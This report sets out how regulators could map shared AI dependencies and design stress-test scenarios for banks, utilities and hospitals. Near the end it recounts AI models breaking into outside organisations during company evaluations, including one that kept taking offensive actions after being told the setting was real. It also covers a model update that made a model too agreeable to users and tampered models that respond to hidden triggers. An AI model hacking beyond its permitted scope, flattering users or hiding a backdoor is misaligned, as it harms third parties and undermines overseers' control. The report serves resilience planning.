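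The Cambridge figures do not show how many critical functions depend on OpenAI, because a small fintech company counts as much as a global bank and four of the five most common uses were in back-office work. However, 48% of the authorities surveyed used OpenAI's models themselves, a dependency that organisers could easily overlook. A regulator that plans to summarise firms' reports with AI during a crisis should include its own systems in the mapping. More authorities than firms were worried about concentration (43% against 28%), possibly because each firm looks mainly at its own contracts.

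The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reviewed their efforts to track AI use in its October 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. The report drew on a survey of FSB members, interviews with authorities, public information and outreach to stakeholders, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that the FSB found monitoring was at an "early stage", and that scarce data and a lack of transparency made dependence on third parties particularly hard to track. Inconsistent definitions and reporting requirements added to these gaps, according to Central Banking's *FSB urges tighter oversight of AI adoption in finance*.

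The Financial Stability Board (FSB) proposes using direct and proxy indicators. A direct indicator might be the number of payment systems that run on a given model, and a proxy might be what banks spend on cloud computing. Proxies are easier to obtain, but they can show a trend without identifying which firms would fail together. In a case study of the AI supply chain, the FSB (2025) identified vulnerabilities related to criticality, concentration and substitutability. A test organiser can assess all three from the fields for function, suppliers and time to switch.

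The FSB followed this in June 2026 with a consultation on 12 practices for firms that adopt AI. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) advises financial institutions to respond by maintaining a central AI inventory, among other steps. If firms keep such inventories, organisers could ask for an extract instead of a new return. The inventories would need regular updating, though. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms in the full UK survey had firm-wide AI policies, but only around half carried out ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their AI systems.

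### Utilities, government and health

New York has gone further by making the inventory compulsory for its utilities. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to describe all their uses of AI within 60 days. They must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted frameworks for AI governance. The process begins with the utilities' own descriptions, although the press calls it an audit.

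The order defines an AI system broadly, as one that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That could include the kind of demand forecasts utilities have run for decades. A broad definition makes the inventory longer, but it also makes it harder for a utility to leave out an awkward system by calling it ordinary software.

The utilities must report their AI use twice a year and state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI (Afreen, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). Ten utilities could all answer "generative" without the commission learning whether they depend on the same model. If the commission also collected each model's name, version and suppliers, it would have most of the information a stress test needs to find correlated failures. Even then, a six-month-old entry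 could describe a model that the provider has since replaced, so organisers would need to update the records just before a test.

Government agencies have moved more slowly. In 2023 the New York state comptroller found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI governance at New York City agencies. Three years later the city had only partly carried out the audit's recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

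In health, the nearest equivalent is the US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI-enabled medical devices that it has authorised. The list does not show which hospitals use the devices or what those hospitals would do without them. Software that drafts notes or schedules staff is generally not a medical device, so it is not listed, even if a hospital needs it to run its emergency department normally.

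### Hidden concentration in numbers

Suppose ten banks each handle a tenth of a country's payments and each buys fraud screening from a different vendor. Seven of the vendors resell the same AI model under their own brands, and the other three each use a model of their own. A common measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. By vendor it is

10 × 0.1² = 0.10

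which is the lowest possible value for ten suppliers. By model, one share is 0.7 and three are 0.1, so the index is

0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52

The index is the probability that two payments picked at random depend on the same supplier. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration. At the level of the model, the banks have the equivalent of about 1.9 suppliers, although they appear to have ten.

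Shared cloud hosting can increase the concentration further. If two of the three independent models run in the same cloud region as the popular one, nine-tenths of payments depend on that region, and the index by region is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The organisers should calculate the index at the layer where the scenario's fault occurs, which gives 0.52 for a faulty model update and 0.82 for the loss of the cloud region. The vendor figure of 0.10 applies only to a fault inside one vendor's own software.

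Incomplete answers make a sector look safer than it is. Suppose only four of the seven resellers reveal their model, and the organisers treat the other three as if each used a different one. The calculated index is then 0.4² + 6 × 0.1² = 0.22, less than half the true value. Counting one supplier as several always lowers the index, because the square of a sum of positive shares is larger than the sum of their squares. The organisers can address this by publishing a range, treating every undisclosed model as different for the lower end and as the most common model for the upper end. Here the range is 0.22 to 0.52, and its width shows how much the missing answers could affect the index.

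The shares should be shares of the critical function, such as payments, rather than shares of the number of banks. If the three banks with independent models each handled 20% of payments, and the seven that share a model handled 40% together, the index by model would fall to 0.4² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.28. If the seven handled 90%, it would rise to about 0.81. The index also leaves out fallbacks. A sector that can switch models in ten minutes is in a much better position than one that needs three months, even if both have an index of 0.52.

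### Confidentiality, security and the reporting burden

Vendors may object to naming the model they resell, because customers could then buy from the AI company directly. Banks may not want competitors to learn how their fraud checks work. The organisers can address much of this concern by using codes in place of model names, because measuring concentration requires knowing that two banks use the same model, but not which model it is. If each firm scrambled the model's name with the same public formula, anyone could scramble the few dozen likely names and look for matches, so a trusted body should assign the codes and keep the key.

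Codes are not enough for the whole exercise, because somebody has to know a provider's name to invite it or check which computing centres it uses. Aggregate results can also reveal information when the group is small. If the organisers announced that seven of the ten banks shared a model, each of the seven might guess that its rivals bought from the same company. A regulator with a legal duty of secrecy is better placed to hold the key to the codes than an industry association whose members compete.

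The security objection is more serious, because a complete map would show an attacker which single model or cloud region to hit and which hospitals or banks had no working fallback. Attackers can already learn a good deal from job advertisements and vendors' published customer lists, but piecing this together takes work, and few companies publish how long they need to switch suppliers.

A better reply is to limit what any one body holds. Firms can keep the full records and give the authority only the function, its share of the market, and the model and suppliers in coded form. The authority can collect fallbacks and switching times shortly before a test, keep them on an isolated system and delete them afterwards. But in a real outage, the authority would want to know at once who was affected and how long they could cope. On balance, it makes sense to keep the coarse map permanently for use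 in emergencies and collect the details afresh for each test, since they go out of date anyway.

The reporting burden depends on how many uses need a full record. In the 2024 survey, the median large UK bank had 39 uses of AI, and firms rated 16% of all uses as highly material. If those figures hold for ten large banks, a full inventory would need 390 records, and one limited to highly material uses would need about 62. At two days' work per record, the limit would reduce the total from 780 days to about 125. The burden is likely to grow, since firms in the survey expected the median number of uses per firm to rise from 9 to 21 within three years.

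This shortcut can miss important uses, because firms rate materiality by the effect on themselves and not by what would happen if every firm lost the same tool on the same day. A bank might rate its customer-service chatbot as unimportant because its call centre could take over. But if ten banks' chatbots fail together and all ten use the same call-centre contractor, customers may be unable to report stolen cards. The organisers can reduce this risk by asking for one line on each remaining use, giving the function, model, supplier and fallback, and requesting a full record wherever the same name keeps appearing.

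Collecting this information also creates work for vendors. A vendor with 300 customers could receive 300 versions of the same questionnaire, each with slightly different definitions. Answering once, directly to the authority, would be less work for the vendor, and the organisers would not have to reconcile 300 second-hand accounts of its answers.

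## Ways an AI service can fail besides going offline

An inventory lets organisers work out which organisations a fault would reach, but they also have to choose the fault. A clean outage, in which the service stops answering everyone, is the obvious choice. It is also the easiest fault to handle, because users notice at once and can switch models or work by hand. Anthropic's model Claude failed at 16:20 UTC on 4 February 2026 and recovered at 16:55, and the company posted its first notice after 19 minutes (Anthropic, *Elevated errors on Claude models*, 2026). In another outage, on 14 August, the company posted a notice after 16 minutes, and the trouble ended eight minutes later (Anthropic, 2026).

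For an organisation that needs half an hour to switch models, switching would have gained five minutes of service in February and none in August. Test organisers should therefore ask participants how long they would wait before switching. Short outages give participants regular practice. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reported that OpenAI had its fourth incident in four days on 25 July 2026.

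Long outages are harder, mainly because they expose dependencies that nobody had listed. Microsoft 365, which includes email and office software, failed on 12 November 2026. Within an hour, users in 74 countries and territories had reported problems, according to ABC News' *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026). Okunytė's *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* (2026) reports that the outage blocked chlorine warnings at a German theme park hotel and 15 guests were injured. Microsoft has since adopted a one-hour recovery target, according to Inquisitr's *Microsoft sets one-hour global recovery target after 24-hour outage* (2026). Microsoft could miss this target, so a test should still include a day-long outage.

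The Microsoft outage, which AI did not cause, also took down the company's AI assistant, Copilot. Most prompts failed or timed out. Microsoft (2026) adds that one version, Copilot Cowork, may have kept responding without access to users' email, files or calendars in the failed system. Such a response is more dangerous than an error message, because the user may not realise that it leaves out, say, this morning's email.

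The table compares a clean outage with nine harder failures. A precedent is close if a widely used AI service failed in the way described, partial if the incident was briefer or involved a different kind of system, and distant if it lacked a central feature of the failure.

| Failure | First sign | Time to notice | Who shares it | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean outage | Error messages | Minutes | All customers of the service | Close |
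| Silent degradation | Scattered complaints | Weeks | Any sector, above all where staff rarely check outputs | Close |
| Update that changes behaviour | Odd results in familiar cases | Days to weeks | Everyone on the newest release | Close |
| Shared false information | Conflict with the original source | Minutes to months | Finance (news), grids (weather), hospitals (drug advice) | Partial |
| Rationed capacity | Slow or refused requests | Minutes to hours | Customers of one provider or computing centre | Partial |
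| Access withdrawn | A legal or contractual notice | At once | One country or one type of customer | Partial |
| Provider insolvency | Financial news, late payments | Months of warning, or none | All the provider's customers | Distant |
| Compromised model | Strange answers to particular inputs | Months, or never | Everyone running the same copy | Distant |
| Agent exceeding its authority | Unexpected entries in access logs | Days to weeks | Firms whose agents can log in to other systems | Partial |
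| Overwhelmed fallback | Errors at the second provider | Minutes | Sectors that chose the same alternative | Partial |

### Wrong answers from a working service

In silent degradation, an AI service stays online but its outputs become worse or biased. This happened to Claude in August and September 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a bug introduced on 5 August sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer texts, which made the answers worse. On 29 August a routine change to how the company distributed traffic increased the misrouting, which peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August. Two more bugs had appeared that week, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

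Anthropic deployed a fix for the first bug on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared. Users had complained since early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. One of the bugs could make the same prompt work on one request and fail on the next, so a user who repeated a query after a suspicious answer might have been wrongly reassured.

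A customer would have had even less chance of noticing. Suppose a bank's staff check 200 of the service's answers a day and normally find that 5% are wrong. A fault then affects 0.8% of requests and makes half of those answers wrong. The error rate rises from 5% to 5.36%, so the staff find an average of 10.7 mistakes a day instead of 10. Chance alone typically moves the daily count by about three. The bank would need about 14,700 checks, or 73 days of checking, for a rise that small to stand two standard deviations above normal. If the fault affected 16% of requests, the daily count would rise to about 24, and the staff would probably notice the same day.

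If forty banks used the service in the same way and pooled their checks, they would reach 14,700 checks in under two days. This is a strong reason to test for silent degradation across a sector. Organisers should ask what each participant routinely measures, what reading would make it stop using the service, and whom it would tell. If organisers announce the fault at the start, participants will not have to find it themselves, which took Anthropic weeks.

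A fault may not affect all customers of the same model equally. At the peak, the first bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service, but only 0.18% of those made through Amazon's cloud platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. One hospital could therefore get a run of bad answers while its neighbour got none. The inventory should record which platform an organisation uses to reach a model, as well as the model's name.

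Updates can change a service's behaviour for every user even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made in spring 2026 to the software around its models. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool, to make answers faster, and it reversed this after 34 days. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's record of its earlier reasoning, which made the model forgetful and repetitive, and it fixed the bug after 15 days. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, and the quality of the code fell. It reversed that change after 4 days.

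The second change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated internal experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. The third had gone through weeks of internal testing, and a 3% drop on one measure appeared only in broader evaluations run during the investigation. Users had noticed sooner, and some told Fortune (2026) or wrote online that they had lost trust in the company. Customers who called the models directly were unaffected, so two banks with the same model in their inventories could have had different experiences.

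An update can also change a model's manner without making it less accurate. OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model agreed with users too readily. A doctor who asks such a model for a second opinion may find that it just repeats the doctor's own. By contrast, users quickly notice an update that breaks the service outright. When OpenAI issued an incompatible configuration update on 25 July 2026, users got errors straight away, and OpenAI restored all services within three hours.

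Once a firm discovers a bad update, it still has to deal with the work done since the update was installed. If a bank had screened 2,000 payments an hour around the clock for 34 days, it would have about 1.6 million decisions to review. Staff reviewing 500 an hour, also around the clock, would need 136 days. Test organisers should ask participants whether they can return to the earlier version and which past decisions they would recheck first. Many would find that they had not recorded which version made each decision.

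Many models can also fail together when each works properly but relies on the same false information, whether from a news report, a weather feed or a medical reference. Switching to a rival model doesn't help if it uses the same source. On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. US share prices fell by about 1%, partly because of automated trading, and recovered within minutes. The agency could deny the story almost at once, but a wrong figure in a drug database or a company's accounts has no obvious owner watching for it and could persist for months.

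The usual defence is a second source. Daly (2026), in *System Downtime Costs Financial Firms $309M a Year*, quotes advice that company treasurers should get their account data through more than one channel in case one goes stale. This works only if the channels are independent, so two newsfeeds that repeat one agency's report count as one source. Testers should ask participants which original source they would consult, how they would reach it without the AI system, and how long they would act on the disputed information in the meantime. Simulations with many AI agents, discussed later, can show how far a false report spreads.

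### Less access, or none

When a provider is short of computing capacity, it has to ration it. Customers may get slower answers, a daily limit or a refusal. OpenAI reports that on 4 March 2026 one of its internal systems carried out a large batch of queued actions at once, which reduced the capacity available to its models. Requests slowed down or failed for about 30 minutes. On 2 June its programming tool, Codex, wrongly refused requests with the error code that normally means "too many requests". A customer who sees that code may waste time looking for a fault in its own software. The June incident also slowed requests even for customers who pay for OpenAI's Priority Processing tier.

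These incidents lasted minutes or hours, but a shortage caused by the loss of a large computing centre could last for weeks. In the earlier payments example, the AI service could check 4,000 payments an hour and received 2,000. A cut in capacity to 2,000 an hour would go unnoticed on a normal day, but the bank could no longer catch up after a disruption. If capacity fell to 1,000 an hour and staff checked another 500, the backlog would grow by 500 an hour. If full capacity returned after T hours, clearing the backlog would take another 0.25T hours, so the bank could tolerate this rationing for 7.2 hours before missing its 6 p.m. deadline. It could tolerate a complete outage for only 5.1 hours, but a provider may fix an outage faster than it can build or rent new capacity.

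Test participants should say which of their AI uses they would switch off first. A bank may find that its marketing department and its payment screening share a quota, and that nobody has authority to stop marketing from using it. In a sector-wide test, the organisers also need to know whether the provider would divide limited capacity equally or by contract, and whether a hospital's contract differs from a retailer's.

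Access can also end through a deliberate decision. A provider may drop a customer or a whole region, a court may order it to stop offering a model, or a government may ban the model or restrict its export. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in the country for about four weeks. Few critical functions relied on it then. A similar order today could cut off all of a country's banks and hospitals that use the service at the same time, even while it ran normally in other countries.

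When a legal order shuts down an AI service, the failure is obvious at once, as in an outage, but the service may never come back, and engineers can't estimate a recovery time. Responding depends more on lawyers than on technicians. Test organizers should ask participants how long they could run without a return date, whether they could still retrieve their records from the provider, and whether the rival they would turn to falls under the same order. A regulator taking part should say whether it could obtain an exemption for critical functions, and how quickly.

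An insolvent AI provider may keep operating for a time under administrators, but its engineers may leave and its cloud supplier may demand payment in advance. Updates and security fixes could stop well before the service does. Builder.ai, a British company backed by Microsoft, entered insolvency proceedings in May 2025. It is a distant precedent because it sold tools for building apps rather than a model that whole sectors shared.

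Financial tests should include the insolvency of an AI provider because it could coincide with losses elsewhere. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that the financing of AI was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and it noted repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn. If those expectations collapsed, a bank could lose money on its AI investments in the same week that its AI supplier ran out of cash. The Bank's current SWES covers only the investment losses. Organisers should ask participants whether they would pay to keep a failing provider running, and whether they would do so jointly with competitors, since each may be tempted to let the others pay.

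### Compromised models and overreaching agents

A model is compromised if somebody has tampered with it. An attacker could alter the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, slip false examples into its training data, or change the hidden instructions that a vendor adds to each request. The model could then behave normally until it received a particular phrase or a request from a particular customer, so routine quality checks would not detect the tampering. A bank that has downloaded a model can compare the file's digital fingerprint with the publisher's. This would reveal a file substituted after publication, but not corrupted training data, because the publisher's own copy would have the same flaw.

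The warning may also fail to reach the people who need it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that knowledge of risks stays within separate companies in the AI supply chain, most likely because of commercial confidentiality. A company may also create a risk without knowing it, or the risk may come from how several companies' products combine. A hospital that bought its tool from a vendor could be the last to hear that a developer had found tampering.

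In July 2026 intruders got into Hugging Face, a repository of AI technology. An attacker with that kind of access could try to replace a model that many organisations download. The break-in alone does not show that anyone altered a model or that others used an altered one, but a test can still simulate this kind of failure. An authority could tell participants to stop using a model immediately, without being able to say what is wrong with it. Participants would have to find every copy, including those inside vendors' products, and decide whether to obey with so little evidence.

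Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that AI models hacked into Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them. OpenAI took more than a week to discover the breach, partly because, according to Tom's Hardware, it usually evaluates several advanced models at once, which produces enormous amounts of monitoring data. Hugging Face had already reported the incident to the FBI by the time OpenAI contacted it.

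Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests. Two of the three had not noticed, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). Anthropic says that each incident involved a single copy of Claude, that the models kept to the exercises they had been given, and that in some cases they tried to stop the task. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, its Mythos 5 model still took offensive actions, which weakens the possible excuse that a model mistook the real world for a simulation.

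These tests measured hacking skill, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent that processes invoices would overstep. They are better evidence about detection, which failed at a leading AI company and at two of the three victims. According to Reed and colleagues, an agent can overstep because the user sets its goal but the agent chooses the means, and its behaviour can drift as it accumulates experience. If many firms run agents on the same model with similar permissions, the same overreach could occur at all of them.

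A limit on each action does not limit the total. Suppose an agent may block payments of up to £10,000 without approval. If it wrongly blocked 100 payments an hour, it could block up to £168 million in a week. OpenAI took more than a week to notice its own problem. A test should check what an agent's login allows it to reach, regardless of its instructions. Participants should also name the person who can revoke that login at 3 a.m. and identify which of the agent's actions they could undo. Failures that arise between several agents, each acting within its authority, need separate treatment.

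### When everyone switches at once

Most of the responses so far end with a switch to an alternative, which can cause a new failure if many organisations switch together. Suppose three AI providers, A, B and C, handle 50%, 30% and 20% of a sector's requests, and each can handle 25% more than its normal load. If A fails and its requests move to B and C, those two have spare capacity for only 12.5% of the sector's total, a quarter of A's normal load. If B and C treat all requests equally, they can answer only 62.5% of them. B's own customers then lose more than a third of their requests, although B is working as designed. Automatic retries would add to the load.

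Microsoft's outage in November followed this pattern inside one company. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from its Teams service had moved to the gateway servers that handle email, and North American demand was at its daily peak. Microsoft says the servers could normally have handled all three. But a hidden defect made them stop responding under the load, and the system automatically sent their traffic to healthy servers around the world, which spread the failure. More than 80% of the affected gateway servers became unresponsive, and the defect had existed since July, according to Lacsina in *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage*. A failover test on a quiet day between July and November could have passed without revealing the defect.

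Moving traffic can also work well. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI engineers directed requests away from a region with reduced capacity and restored service within an hour of the first errors. Five days earlier, a routing change had concentrated ChatGPT's web traffic on too little capacity, and OpenAI reversed it after about 40 minutes of overload. The outcomes differed because of the spare capacity at the receiving end, which customers cannot see.

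There is less evidence of users rushing from one AI company to another. When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed on 3 September 2026, Claude's users received "overloaded" errors, according to *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a summary by the outage tracker IsDown. The summary says Claude's trouble lasted about three hours, which means it began around 13:15 UTC, before OpenAI's routing error, which Xinhua says started at 14:43. People leaving ChatGPT therefore could not have started Claude's problem, though they could have made it worse.

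Organisers can check for this before the exercise by asking each participant which provider it would switch to and how many requests it would send. They can then add up the requests for each provider and ask how many it could accept on a busy Monday morning. If a provider could take only a quarter of them, participants will have to agree which functions move first, and the functions that wait will need staff who can do the work by hand.

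## Writing the scenario and setting its severity

To turn one of these failures into a scenario, the organisers have to decide whom it hits, how long it lasts and what would count as coping. They can do this in seven steps, specifying the fault only in the third. The Investment Association's *Operational Resilience* (2024), a guide that draws on the work of 14 UK investment firms, explains that it is better to start from the harm and ask whether the firm could recover, because a given cause may do little harm to an important service.

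### The seven steps

The organisers first pick a critical function and follow it from start to finish. Emergency triage, for instance, runs from a patient's arrival to when staff know how urgent the case is, and AI may affect only one step. *Scenario testing*, guidance from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority for banks and insurers, says the test plan should cover every step.

Next they set the impact tolerance, which for an AI service needs more than a time limit. Under the PRA's guidance, a service that keeps running without sufficient integrity is outside its tolerance. If a hospital's tolerance requires only that triage resume within 30 minutes, a model that never stops but ranks patients wrongly would pass. A better tolerance would require every emergency patient to have a correct priority within 30 minutes of arrival.

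The third step is to choose the failure. The FCA's *SYSC 15A.5 Scenario testing* requires financial firms to test each important service against a range of adverse circumstances. The Investment Association lists five kinds that the FCA wants firms to consider: corrupted data, missing staff or buildings, an unavailable supplier, trouble at other firms, and lost or reduced technology. A biased model doesn't fit neatly into any of these, because its data may be intact and its supplier is still available, so organisers who work down the list could miss it.

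The fourth step is to set the scenario's reach and duration. The inventory shows how many organisations the fault would affect. For duration, the Investment Association suggests a short and a long figure for each kind of disruption: 12 to 24 hours for the loss of a technology provider that the whole sector relies on, 24 to 48 hours for corrupted data, and 72 hours to two weeks for ransomware. A scenario may be too mild if the disruption is shorter than this, and may start to seem implausible if it is longer.

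These ranges suit cases where a resource is visibly missing. But the first of the 2025 Claude bugs lasted 30 days, 15 times the upper figure for corrupted data. A scenario with a silent fault needs two durations, the time until somebody detects the fault and the time to repair it.

Fifth, the organisers write a timeline. CPMI-IOSCO's *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026), guidance for payment and settlement systems from international bodies of central banks and securities regulators, suggests considering the most difficult moment for a disruption, such as shortly before the day's settlement is complete. That advice suits cyber attacks, because an attacker can choose the hour. Nagaraj and Lee treat a bad update as a shock whose timing nobody chooses, and such a shock has only a 1 in 168 chance of striking in the worst hour of the week. An accident scenario is more believable if the fault starts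 when a provider might normally install an update and its consequences later reach the most difficult moment.

The sixth step is to decide what participants know and when. In the scenario for a Danish test of the securities market, attackers manipulated trading data for weeks before anyone discovered it, so the backups were suspect too. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Stress Test of Operational Resilience* (2026) describes how the 11 participating firms helped write this scenario and how the organisers prepared data sets to simulate the corruption. An AI test could similarly give participants a batch of model outputs with a hidden bias. Participants who helped write the scenario will know what to look for. This matters little in a test of recovery, but a test of detection needs one group to write the scenario and another to respond to it.

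The organisers define pass and fail before they see results. A hospital passes if it stays within its tolerance. The sector needs its own limit, such as the share of all emergency patients who may go without a correct priority, because many small breaches can add up to a national problem.

A firm can fail a test without having done anything wrong. The PRA wants firms to include scenarios in which they expect to exceed their tolerances, because managers and supervisors learn from seeing where the limit is. Some of the investment firms worried that this would lead to ever harsher scenarios. As a compromise, they suggested starting with a baseline scenario that the firm should survive, to which testers add "stress factors" until it no longer can. The results then show both whether the firm passed the baseline and which added factor made it fail.

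### "Severe but plausible" without a loss history

UK regulators left "severe but plausible" undefined so that firms could fit it to their own size and business. The Investment Association warns against confusing plausibility with probability, because many improbable events have happened. The PRA also does not expect firms to spend much time on the relative probability of incidents, because an impact tolerance assumes that an incident has already occurred.

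This helps with AI, where nobody can estimate the probability of the scenario. The writers of a recession scenario can study many past recessions. Suppose instead that banks, grids and hospitals have relied on shared AI models for three years without a fault that harmed all of them at once. If such faults occur at random at a constant rate of r a year, the probability of three years without one is e^(−3r), which is 5% when r = 1. Three years without such a fault therefore cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate just below one a year. Ruling out a rate of one every 20 years would take 60 years without a fault, and providers would have replaced the models many times by then.

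Severity is also hard to fix in advance because, as Risk and Resilience Hub's *Scenario Testing* argues, it is a property of the system's response rather than of the conditions, which determine only plausibility. A two-hour failure of a triage model may cause little trouble on a quiet night but a great deal on a winter Monday. The organisers still have to choose the conditions, but they should run the scenario at several strengths before calling any version severe.

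### Incidents, dependency data and experts

Past incidents, such as the outages and bugs described earlier, are the best guide to duration. The Cabinet Office's *Technological failure at a systemically important retail bank* also provides an official benchmark, a "reasonable worst-case scenario" in which the bank's critical technology fails and a two-day partial outage follows. CPMI-IOSCO recommends comparing a draft scenario with real incidents, including some from outside the organisation. But past incidents may understate the reach of the next one, because AI use is growing.

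Dependency data can correct for this. If an old fault affected three hospitals and the inventory now lists 60 with the same model, the scenario should include all 60. The inventory does not show how long the fault would last or how wrong the answers would be.

Experts have to estimate the rest, such as the size of the bias or the time a rival provider would need to add capacity. ORX's *AI Scenario Development Handbook* (2024) offers banks practical guidance based on data from and discussions with subscribers to its scenario service. But in *Industrialising the challenge process*, the risk specialist Nedim Baruh observes that it is hard to show that expert judgements about rarely observed losses are robust. The organisers can at least question the experts separately and record their reasons. If half of them expect a rival provider to add capacity in an hour and the others say a week, the test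 should include both times.

### Working back from an unacceptable outcome

In a reverse stress test, the organisers choose the outcome first, so they don't have to guess how bad the scenario should be. The steps below use an invented country in which three AI models handle most emergency triage.

1. State the unacceptable outcome in numbers. Here, 40% of emergency patients go without reliable triage for 12 hours.
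2. List the parts of the service that could fail. Hospitals with 30% of the patients use Model A, 25% use Model B, 15% use Model C, and the rest triage by hand.
3. Find the smallest combinations that produce the outcome. No single model is enough, but any two are: A and B together serve 55% of patients, A and C serve 45%, and B and C serve 40%.
4. Remove the combinations that working fallbacks would contain. If every hospital on Model B has enough nurses to triage by hand, only A and C remain.
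5. Look for a single cause behind each remaining combination. The suppliers' answers reveal that A and C run in the same cloud region, so the loss of that region would be enough.
6. Judge whether the cause could last long enough. Twelve hours is the lower end of the Investment Association's range for a provider of this kind.
7. Write the scenario forwards from the cause, without revealing the chosen outcome to the participants.

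The organisers have found a severe scenario without estimating the chance that two models would fail independently on the same day. They have also found something to fix, since moving Model C to another region would remove this route to the outcome.

The ECB's *Preparing for the unknown* (2026) draws lessons from a reverse stress test of banks' geopolitical risk. The ECB fixed the outcome, a fall of at least three percentage points in a bank's core capital ratio, and each bank worked out which geopolitical events could cause it. This approach suits a risk that differs from bank to bank. With shared AI, an authority should carry out steps 3 to 5 itself, because a hospital using Model A cannot see where Model C runs.

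The search can get large, since a sector with 30 shared components has 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible groups of three. A computer can check all of these against the inventory in moments, but people must still judge which causes are believable. The method also finds only combinations of recorded components and links.

### The shared scenario library

Organisers can start from the Dynamic Scenario Library published by the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which brings together UK financial firms and authorities. UK Finance, the industry's trade body, describes the library as a guide to the severe but plausible scenarios that firms are testing. The library also feeds into CMORG's register of the main operational risks to the sector. CMORG gives no likelihoods in the register. It treats every listed risk as severe but plausible and leaves each firm to assess what the risk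 would mean for its own business.

CMORG's AI Taskforce has published two AI scenarios, both of them cyber attacks. According to Breeden, they are based on attackers' use of new AI technologies. Neither starts from a fault in a model that the firms themselves rely on. International plans also tend to focus on cyber attacks. Sellers (2026) reports in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* that G7 finance ministers have approved tabletop exercises on frontier AI. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England is also preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate during simultaneous cyber incidents.

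Cyber scenarios are a reasonable priority after a year in which AI became much better at finding software flaws, and organisers can adapt them to cover AI failures. In one of CPMI-IOSCO's examples, an insider corrupts the software that checks settlement results at the end of a busy day. Discrepancies appear among the participants, and nobody has a reliable audit trail. Organisers could replace the insider with a faulty AI update and keep almost the same timeline. The response would differ because there would be no intruder to shut out, the provider would have to make the repair, and staff would have less reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

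### The Monday scenario

The following invented scenario applies the seven steps to three sectors at once. At 06:00 on a Monday, an AI company installs an update that makes its model give too little weight to the most recent figures. Many financial firms use the model for trading and for treasury decisions (how much cash to hold and where). Grid operators in five areas use it to forecast load (the demand for electricity), and 60 of the country's 200 hospitals (30%) use it for triage.

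The tolerances differ by sector. Financial firms must make every payment due that day, grid operators must meet demand without cutting anyone off, and hospitals must give every emergency patient a correct priority within 30 minutes.

| Time | What happens | What participants know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 06:00 | The update takes effect | Nothing; the service answers at normal speed |
| 08:00 | Treasurers and traders begin to act on biased forecasts | Nothing unusual |
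| 10:00 | A bank has less cash than predicted, demand in one grid area exceeds its forecast, and a nurse questions two rankings | Each sees only its own oddity |
| 12:30 | A hospital asks its vendor whether the model is working | The vendor replies that there is no outage |
| 15:00 | The provider confirms the fault | All customers learn that outputs since 06:00 are unreliable |
| 15:00 to 18:00 | Customers switch to their fallbacks together | Rival providers refuse some requests, and staffing agencies run out of people |
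| 18:00 | The provider restores the earlier version | The model works again, but nobody has a list of the wrong answers |

Each fallback could handle a participant's full workload if that participant used it alone, but only 60% of it when everyone switches at once. The nine hours to detection and three to repair are judgements. With these timings, the fault is much harder to spot than an outage but far easier than the Claude bug, and the discovery comes in the afternoon, when markets are still open and the evening peak in electricity demand is approaching. As a stress factor, the organisers could make the provider's first repair attempt fail.

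### Changing the time to detection

The time to detection influences what the scenario tests more than any other assumption does. Suppose each of the 60 hospitals receives ten emergency patients an hour, day and night, and the fault gives one patient in 50 too low a priority. Until the fault is detected, 12 of the 600 patients arriving each hour get the wrong priority. After detection, nurses take over for three hours and can assess only 60% of new arrivals, so 240 more patients join the queue each hour.

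| Fault detected after | Patients to recheck | Wrong priorities among them | Queue of new patients when the model returns | What the scenario mainly tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 150 | 3 | 720 | Capacity of the fallback |
| 9 hours | 5,400 | 108 | 720 | Noticing the fault, then switching under pressure |
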